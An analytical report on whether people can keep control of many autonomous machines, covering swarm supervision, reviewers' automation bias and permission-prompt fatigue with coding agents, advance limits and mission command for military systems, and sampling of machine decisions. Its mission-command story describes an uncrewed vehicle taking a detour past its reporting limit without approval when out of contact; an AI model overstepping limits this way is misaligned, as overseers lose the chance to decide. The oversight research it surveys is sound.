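OFFSET did not test whether a commander could make those moral decisions. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and other things the vehicles had to find. A vehicle's camera read the code on each tag, and software looked up its meaning. This let the teams concentrate on building larger swarms, but it removed the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the commander's workload.

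A commander would have had little visual information to check. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could carry few of them. Vehicles lost contact altogether inside buildings, where decisions about entering homes and approaching people are often most sensitive.

A person can also complete a mission without judging each moral decision along the way. If a commander sends 20 drones to survey a block of flats and they find the person they are looking for, the mission succeeds even if they also film families in their bedrooms. The low rate of overload is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm, but it does not show that the same person would have had time to consider what the swarm did to each resident, since the exercise did not require it.

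### Software agents

The fan-out formula also applies to software agents, though much of the interaction time goes into reading what an agent has done. Suppose an agent can work for 45 minutes without a person. If checking its work takes one minute, one person could supervise 46 agents. If checking takes 15 minutes, one person could supervise four.

Longer runs do not necessarily raise fan-out. If an agent ran for 90 minutes and its work took 30 minutes to check, fan-out would still be four. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with robots. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user gained nothing.

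Evidence on how people cope with many agents is harder to find than evidence on drones. Richard and colleagues argue that when agents in military command adapt and delegate work to one another, operators understand less of what is happening, have less time to intervene and have more to supervise. They name experiments with operators as a priority for future research. Until someone runs them, claims about how many agents a person can oversee rest largely on guesses about how long a proper check takes. A supervisor who spends one minute checking each agent may keep all 46 running, but could easily miss a bad decision made during 45 minutes of work.

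## Do human reviewers still catch errors when decisions come in large numbers?

A reviewer who has enough time for every decision may still approve bad ones. In two experiments from 2026, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful actions that software agents proposed. The rate was lowest among people who could see how the agent's earlier steps led to the request, and highest among those who answered routine requests until a dangerous one appeared.

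Reviewers may trust the machine too much, stop looking closely because errors are rare, tire of repeated requests, or lack the skill to recognise an error. These problems can get worse as the number of decisions grows, even if an organisation has enough reviewers to prevent a backlog.

### Trusting the machine's answer

The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%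 and 45.5%.

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that made so many mistakes, so the results don't predict how many errors radiologists miss in practice.

Other experiments suggest a weaker effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public, who were young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%.

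Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training in AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In 29 others, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake, so they made slightly more errors after seeing the estimate than before.

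Participants in both experiments gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from being misled by it. However, the pathology percentage also includes cases in which the AI was right, and the aircraft percentages appear to as well. This makes them look lower in comparison with the mammogram results, which cover only wrong suggestions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Someone reviewing hundreds of decisions has a strong reason to save effort on each one, and approving often takes a single click while rejecting requires an explanation.

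### When errors are rare

Reviewers can become less careful when a machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Fewer errors may get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch half of them, so five get through. If a better version makes one error in 1,000 and reviewers catch only a tenth of its errors, an average of 0.9 get through. Fewer people are harmed, but the reviewers now add very little to safety because they catch an average of only 0.1 errors per 1,000 decisions, down from five.

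Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

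These figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic published them to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic does not say whether the number of prompts before the dangerous one was random. If it was not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

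The experiment also cannot separate falling vigilance from fatigue. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned to expect another harmless one, and may also be tired of answering. Researchers could separate the two by giving every tester the same number of prompts and varying how many are dangerous.

### Repeated requests for approval

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this figure alone is not evidence of carelessness.

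Other evidence makes carelessness more plausible. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Before a small experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

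*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine but does not show what the script will do. Better prompts might have helped in those cases, but they would not help people who have turned prompts off.

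Claude Code's users are much more critical of the plans the agent presents before it starts work than of permission prompts. They reject 39% of plans. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, and rejecting one can save the user hours of unwanted work. Many rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors, but it shows that the same people will refuse when a decision seems worth their attention.

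People who review an agent's plan can still miss errors if the agent then does something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. A user could examine the plan closely and then approve without scrutiny a command that departs from it.

### Losing the skill to judge

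Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not work significantly faster on average. In the main experiment, which had 52 participants, mostly junior developers, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

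This experiment shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. It covered a single short session, so it cannot show how fast experts would lose skills they already have. The evidence on experts is more anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models.

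Failing to train new experts could weaken review years later. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. If beginners learn the job by following suggestions, fewer of them may learn to resist wrong ones.

### What happened to code review at one company

Programming offers a long record of how review changes when output rises. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it.

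By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
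| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The merge rate fell slightly, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly.

Reviewers may have kept up. If they had let many more faults through, developers would presumably have had to undo or repair more of their work. He and colleagues compared what each developer did after merging AI-written code and after merging other code in the same month. Within a week of merging AI-written code, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix and about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same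 author in the same month. Automated reviewers may have caught faults that people used to find, leaving human reviewers with less to comment on.

The other reading is that review became shallower. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number without one roughly quadrupled.

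Human review clearly became thinner, but it is less clear whether more faults got through. A high merge rate doesn't show that reviewers caught faults, because approving everything would also produce a high rate. Reverts are only slightly better evidence, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

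The company could find out by randomly sampling pull requests from before and after the rise. Experienced engineers would review both samples closely, without knowing the date or whether AI wrote the code, and count the serious faults that the original reviewers missed. A similar number per pull request would support the first reading, and a higher number in the later sample would support the second. Records showing how long each review took and which later failures came from code that nobody had commented on would help explain the result.

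Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading AI projects left fewer comments per line of code as output grew. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although projects merged the agents' pull requests faster.

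Some projects may be skipping review selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This looks like a sensible response to limited time, provided that the skipped changes are the safer ones. Changes to tests are not always harmless, because a faulty test can conceal a fault elsewhere.

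### Reviewing targets in war

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that people had often spent only about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal requirements.

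In a footnote to their study of cadets, Kahn and colleagues judge that the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Relying on a later press report, they attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. The footnote cannot settle what happened in Gaza. But if commanders set the acceptable confidence level too low, that was the important decision, and more time per target might not have corrected it.

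Whether 20 seconds is enough also depends on how much review came before and what the reviewer has to judge. It could be a reasonable final check after analysts have spent hours on a case, but it is very little if nobody else has looked. Cadets could identify many aircraft in ten seconds because the evidence was in the picture, but nobody can tell from a brief look at a man whether he belongs to an armed group.

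For 2026, there is more evidence about how fast targeting happens than about how carefully people do it. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

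Before that war, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. A much smaller staff leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake, though many of those 2,000 were probably not checking targets.

Faster preparation could give commanders more time to think about each attack or let them carry out more attacks in the same time. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how long people spent on each proposed target, how many they rejected and how often the rejections were right. Kahn and colleagues give none of these figures for the Iran war.

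### What makes review work better

Better information can make a large difference to whether reviewers catch errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what led up to them. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor, who is an allowed recipient but is not supposed to receive that data.

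Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
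| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is less clear that arranging the information well helped, because the difference between the last two displays could be zero after statistical adjustment. The volunteers' task was also easier in some ways than most reviewers' work, since they judged only 12 requests and half of them were unsafe.

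Reviewers took twice as long with the best display as with the short description, so the best display can let more unsafe requests through when many arrive. A reviewer could judge about 220 requests an hour with short descriptions, or 108 with the best display. Suppose 220 requests arrive each hour, and any that nobody reviews go ahead. With short descriptions, the reviewer sees them all and 55% of the unsafe ones get through. With the best display, the reviewer sees only about half, and if these are a random half, 63% of the unsafe ones get through.

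The slower, more accurate review is therefore worse in this example unless somebody selects the cases so that the half the reviewer sees contains about 60% or more of the unsafe requests. Blocking every unreviewed request would also prevent harm, but it would stop half the agents' work.

Clearer displays can have drawbacks. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which a display helped people find errors in agents' work faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's medical advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in bad advice. A reviewer probably benefits more from evidence they can check, such as the invoice file, than from a persuasive explanation of why the machine is right.

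It may also help for people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the pathologists and cadets did. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. But having people judge first means doing much of the work twice, which an organisation could do for a few serious decisions but not for thousands of routine ones.

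More time does not always reduce the number of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists followed bad advice in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. This could matter a great deal where only large misjudgements change the treatment.

Training looks promising, but the cadets were also more skilled at the task, so their results don't show whether training itself helped. They did respond sensibly to information about their adviser, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Training of this kind depends on someone having tested the system properly, so that reviewers have accurate information about its reliability.

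Some results from ordinary work are encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. The trial did not test whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake.

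Reviewers need a reason to check and the freedom to refuse. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. There is less experimental evidence about the freedom to refuse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers could reject a pull request, but management's target counted merged pull requests, so each rejection made it harder to reach.

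Rejecting a machine's output helps only when the reviewer's judgement is better than the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

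## Can people keep control through limits and commands set in advance?

The main reply to the worry about large numbers is that a decision made in advance takes about as long for a thousand machines as for one. A person who forbids one drone to fly low over civilians can give the same order to a thousand with almost no extra effort, whereas supervision and review need more people as the number of machines grows. If most moral decisions could be made in advance, a small group might keep control of a very large fleet.

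### One surveillance drone, three ways to divide the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues explain their team design patterns using the example of a drone that surveys an area at low altitude, as the operation plan requires. Civilians then turn up unexpectedly. The drone can inspect the area thoroughly if it stays low, but flying higher would protect the civilians' privacy.

In one pattern, a person monitors the drone and takes over when civilians appear, then weighs the two values and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher. In another, the person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule throughout the mission. In a third, the drone's software detects that the situation is morally sensitive and hands the decision to a person.

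With many drones, these patterns need very different amounts of labour. Suppose 1,000 drones each come across civilians once an hour. In the first pattern, people have to watch 1,000 video feeds. In the third, they receive 1,000 requests an hour, while a rule that was set beforehand produces none. At 30 seconds each, the requests would take more than eight people working without a break, or about 12 with enough slack to keep the queue short.

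The rule works only if the drones can recognise civilians. If their software misses one group in 100, they will fly low over ten groups an hour without anyone knowing. People have decided what should happen when civilians are present, but the software still determines whether any are present. The third pattern has the same weakness.

A fixed rule also removes discretion. The person in the first pattern might keep the drone low because someone below seems to be planting a bomb, but the rule forbids this. Designers could combine the patterns by having the drone fly high over civilians by default and ask a person only when there is a specific reason to go lower. If one encounter in 20 gave such a reason, the 1,000 drones would send 50 requests an hour, which one person could answer in 25 minutes.

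Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that no pattern guarantees control by itself. They expect it will take researchers years to work out what each context requires.

### Restricting where a machine may act

People can also decide in advance where a machine may be used, to keep it within its moral operational design domain (the conditions in which it behaves acceptably). Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for example, that an army could allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but ban them in towns, where they are more likely to meet civilians. If a system can do great harm and is too unpredictable to control, its domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban. The researchers prefer such restrictions to banning a whole technology, because rejecting a robot that fails in some conditions could expose soldiers to enemy fire in conditions where it would have worked.

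The Goalkeeper naval anti-missile gun shows why restricting the context in which a weapon is used can work. Crews use its autonomous mode on open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Schraagen notes that such guns date from the 1970s and do not need AI. Operators set limits on features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. They switch the gun on, supervise it and can physically disable it if it stops responding.

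Even so, these guns destroy friendly targets that match the profile. Using them safely therefore depends partly on keeping friendly aircraft from approaching like a missile, which a navy can try to do at sea.

Restricting a system to certain settings works best when the boundary is easier to check than the moral question it stands for. A ship's crew can see that they are on open water, and this won't change during an attack. A drone can compare its position with a map and stay out of a city. Few settings are that simple. A limit such as "only where there are no civilians" depends on where people are, which maps don't show and which can change within a minute.

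### Commanding machines instead of controlling them

Some researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command" and have developed the idea in two ways. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do something similar for a machine during a specified period when people cannot intervene. Devitt has in mind many machines acting in parallel, machines too fast for people to follow, and machines so slow that nobody could stay attentive.

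The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation, decision-making and military operations. Together they run the machine through scenarios, slowing down a cyber-defence system and speeding up an undersea surveillance vessel so that people can follow the decisions. The directive covers:

- what the machine can do, and in which terrain and weather;
- which missions it may carry out, within what limits;
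- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions;
- safety procedures and the records the machine must keep.

The plan also has to cover what the machine will not do. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel is near a stranded boat with citizens on board. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should help.

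During the mission, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the options the directive allows. When contact resumes, it sends the commander a record of what it did. Devitt argues that commanders cannot take moral responsibility for the result, even if they signed the directive, when they received only part of the relevant information, selected to suit someone's agenda.

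Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives, so that later ones take less work than the first. One directive could presumably serve every system of the same type on similar missions. The work would then grow with the number of system types and missions, much as refinement does.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. Commanders state the purpose, limits and desired result of a mission and leave the method to subordinates. Devitt's machine takes only actions that people have authorised for particular scenarios, whereas a machine under mission command works out its own actions within the commander's intent. It may also divide its task and delegate parts to other machines, so one order could reach a very large group.

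Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks one partly hidden from the enemy. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time.

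The vehicle slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2–3%, so the vehicle only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should, and the detour does seem sensible. But the commander had not said what the vehicle should do if it could not report. The 5% limit was supposed to bring a person back into the decision. Instead, the vehicle gained authority when it could not reach anyone, and there was little left to decide by the time the commander approved the detour.

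The four approaches leave different matters to the machine:

| Approach | What people specify | What the machine works out | When its authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set beforehand | No low flight over civilians | Whether there are civilians below | At the end of the mission |
| Restriction by context (Goalkeeper) | Open water, and limits on speed and angle of approach | Which objects match the profile | When the crew switches it off |
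| Advance control directive | Missions, permitted actions and a period without contact | Which scenario it is in and which permitted action fits | At the end of the period |
| Mission command | Purpose, limits, desired result and when to report | How to achieve the result | In principle at the limits, though the vehicle in the story went past one |

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Outlook India (2026) notes that Ukraine's state news agency first reported two deaths and nine injuries, so the attack was publicly known before anyone reported how the drone had worked.

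The account of how the drone chose its target comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which other outlets have retold. According to Hindustan Times, the investigation found that operators had sent about six drones without radio links towards the station, 14 km from the front line. As this drone approached, its software chose a target, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

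The Times relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators who had examined wreckage. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drones target autonomously. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that this alone would not prove software chose the target, because a drone can fly a pre-programmed route. Code on an unencrypted Nvidia computer is stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts said it showed that the system had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

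It is less clear which drone this evidence came from. Hindustan Times attributes it to the computer of the drone that killed the three people. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones the Times' journalists saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, so some of the evidence may be about this type of drone rather than the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian authorities say Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, according to 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*.

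If the account is right, people had set some strict limits. Operators chose a particular petrol station and decided when to launch. Developers chose which kinds of object the software would look for.

Without a radio link, the operators could not approve the final target or call the drone back. The published accounts do not mention any check for people nearby, or any instruction to turn away if the drone could not reach the tanks. The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station.

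The three people therefore seem to have died because the approach failed, not because the software picked the wrong object. A piloted drone can also hit a wall, though a pilot might have seen the people and broken off the attack.

Better target recognition would not have solved the main problem, which was the decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. If the drone had hit the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. A restriction like Goalkeeper's would have ruled out the flight, because a missed attack over a city can easily kill someone. A properly prepared advance control directive would have had to cover what the drone should do if people were nearby or a building was in the way. But both methods protect civilians only if the people who set the limits want to protect them. Limits set in advance can carry out a commander's indifference as reliably as a commander's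 care. (Who should answer for these deaths is a separate question.)

### How long should an order last?

An order can become outdated while a machine is still following it. Civilians may enter the area after launch, or a fighter may surrender. Devitt admits that the medical precedent, advance care directives, is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that these directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations beforehand cannot cover every possibility.

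Devitt replies that a machine differs from a patient because people can limit its functions and it will not change its mind. Limiting its functions does help, since people then have fewer situations to plan for. But a machine that cannot change its mind could make the problem worse by continuing to follow instructions that no longer fit.

A more promising remedy is to make orders expire quickly. Suppose a commander sends 1,000 drones to 1,000 separate areas, all empty at launch, and that in any ten minutes there is a 5% chance that civilians will enter an empty area and stay. Civilians will be in about 50 of the areas after ten minutes and about 460 after two hours. An order that expires after ten minutes avoids most of this risk.

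Renewing the orders takes people, however. With a ten-minute limit, the 1,000 drones would need 6,000 renewals an hour. If a person spent 30 seconds checking the area before each renewal, the work would occupy 50 people without a break. A two-hour limit would reduce that to just over four. Short time limits bring back much of the supervision that advance decisions were meant to replace, unless one check can cover many drones in the same place or the drones return when their time runs out.

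### Categories and particular targets

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who study autonomous weapons, distinguish guided munitions, where a person knows the specific target, from loitering munitions, which search a wide area for anything in a general class, such as tanks or radars. Schraagen considers this difference smaller than it looks, because people also program the class. He distinguishes "platform autonomy", a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets, from "mission autonomy", which concerns what the weapon should do and within which constraints. People, often hundreds of them, decide those things.

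Choosing a category of target is a form of control, as Schraagen says, but this does not show that the control is sufficient, since people set some parameters of every machine. The more objects in the area match the category, the more the person leaves to the software. A petrol station may have two or three propane tanks, so choosing "propane tanks at this station" comes close to choosing a particular target, while a whole city may have hundreds. By this measure, the Zaporizhzhia operators left less to software than someone who sends Hornets to search a long stretch of road for military vehicles.

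Software also tends to make more mistakes in a larger area because it sees more objects. If it wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the objects that aren't targets, it has a 2% chance of a false match when it sees 20 of them, and it makes five false matches on average when it sees 5,000. Schraagen acknowledges that general classes increase the risk of false matches and that wide areas increase the danger to bystanders where people live. An enemy can also exploit a category. Devitt describes software that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95% confidence.

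Commanders could therefore keep more control by limiting weapons to a narrow category of targets within a small area. This works for a fuel depot in a known location, but it is much less useful against vehicles that move and hide, which are the targets armies most want weapons to search for.

### What groups do

Machines can each follow their instructions and still produce a result that nobody ordered. Suppose 500 drones are each limited to filming any one house for a minute. If they pass over the same house one after another and each films for the full minute, together they film its residents for more than eight hours without any drone exceeding its limit.

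Devitt accepts that a directive may not fully explain such emergent behaviour, and suggests testing swarms in simulation against many different risks and using the results to help people write guidance. These tests could reveal the problem with the house, but only if someone thought to measure the total time.

Designers could then set a limit for the group, such as five minutes per house for all the drones together. Orders to a whole group, like the tactics in the OFFSET exercise, need such limits. But the drones would have to share records of what they had filmed, and jamming could prevent that. Assigning each drone its own streets beforehand would require no radio link, though some streets would go unsearched if a drone were lost.

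### How broad can a command be?

A commander could order a swarm to "neutralise threats in this district" and claim to have decided everything that followed, even though the machines determined what counted as a threat. If such an order qualified as meaningful human command, the standard would require almost nothing of people.

Hepworth and colleagues want clear limits, reporting triggers and realistic training as well as a statement of purpose. The orders in their story were quite specific. Their approach would also rule out a swarm that nobody had tested and certified for its mission. But they acknowledge that limits are hard to build from a commander's intent when that intent depends on context.

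People can easily misjudge how well a machine has understood them. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could take this for loyalty, but the behavior comes from a quirk in how the software weights familiar data. A commander might also assume that a machine has grasped the purpose of an order when it has only learned something that looked similar in training.

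Trainers could test whether a command has enough content by asking the commander to predict what the machine will do. Before a mission, they could present 50 simulated situations, record the commander's prediction for each, and then run the simulations. A commander who gets 48 right has a good idea of what the order means in practice, but one who gets only 30 right has left much of that for the software to determine. Such a test would fit well with Devitt's planning sessions, though it would cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

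### Machines that make the moral judgement

All these methods are meant to leave moral decisions to people. An artificial moral agent would instead make the decisions itself, using a computational model of morality. The surveillance drone, for example, would work out how high to fly over civilians without a prior rule or a call to its operator. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the technology as still at a very early stage.

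Machines that make moral decisions themselves would be attractive in large numbers because they could handle cases that no rule had foreseen without taking up anyone's time. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow that people might control them indirectly by supplying the machines' values, but say that this method would need even more thorough evaluation than the others. Critics object that the machine still makes the moral decision, and that a machine unable to feel grief, fear or regret may only simulate morality shallowly.

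For control, the lack of feelings seems the weaker objection. People can rely on a rule against flying low because they know what it requires, even though the rule involves no feelings. It is harder to know what a drone using a learned model will do in a new case, even for the people whose values the model was built from. In the food-donation study, the formulas that software learned from people's choices failed to match about 17% of their answers to new comparisons. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 moral decisions an hour would depart from those people's judgement about 170 times. Many of these might be close calls, but some could be serious.

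Whether this counts as human control depends on how much a person must have decided in advance. Someone who endorses a set of values has not decided what to do about the family under the drone, so a strict reading of TNO's definition excludes these machines. They could qualify under the Delft account in principle, but its tracing condition would be hard to meet because few people could understand today's learned models well enough to answer for what the models do.

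Using the model only to recognise moral problems, as in the third pattern, avoids much of this dispute because a person still makes the decision. But that requires a working link and someone free to answer, and the Zaporizhzhia drone could not have contacted anyone. People have to decide beforehand what such a machine should do when it detects a problem and gets no reply. A surveillance drone can climb, and a weapon can abandon its attack. A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier may have no harmless option, because the soldier could die if it stops to wait.

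## Can sampling and machine monitors stretch human review?

Even when people set limits in advance, someone has to check whether the machines kept to them. The invented fleet of 100,000 machines makes a million consequential decisions a day. Spending a minute reviewing each one would take about 2,083 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Few organisations would pay for that, so people will review only some decisions. They can pick cases at random, or a machine monitor can select the ones that look wrong.

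### Random samples

Suppose a fraction *p* of all decisions are wrong and reviewers examine *n* decisions at random. Their chance of seeing at least one error is one minus the chance of a clean test:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

By the rule of three, reviewing a sample of 3,000 decisions gives a 95% chance of seeing an error if one decision in 1,000 is wrong. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of work, which six or seven people could do in a day. The chance hardly changes with the number of decisions the fleet makes. It is still 95% with ten million decisions a day, and 97% with only 10,000.

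Rarer errors need larger samples. If the fleet gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a day, a sample of 3,000 cases has only a 26% chance of including an error. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers could examine 30,000 cases a day, which would take 63 people, or continue with 3,000 a day for ten days, by which time the fleet would have made about 1,000 errors. Both options assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognised only half, they would have to examine twice as many cases.

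Reviewers can find errors much more easily if they know where to look. Suppose all of a day's 100 errors occur among 1,000 decisions in one foggy town. A random sample of 3,000 decisions from the whole fleet would include about three from that town. If reviewers drew just 30 cases from that town, they would have a 96% chance of seeing an error, but someone would first have to suspect that fog was causing errors.

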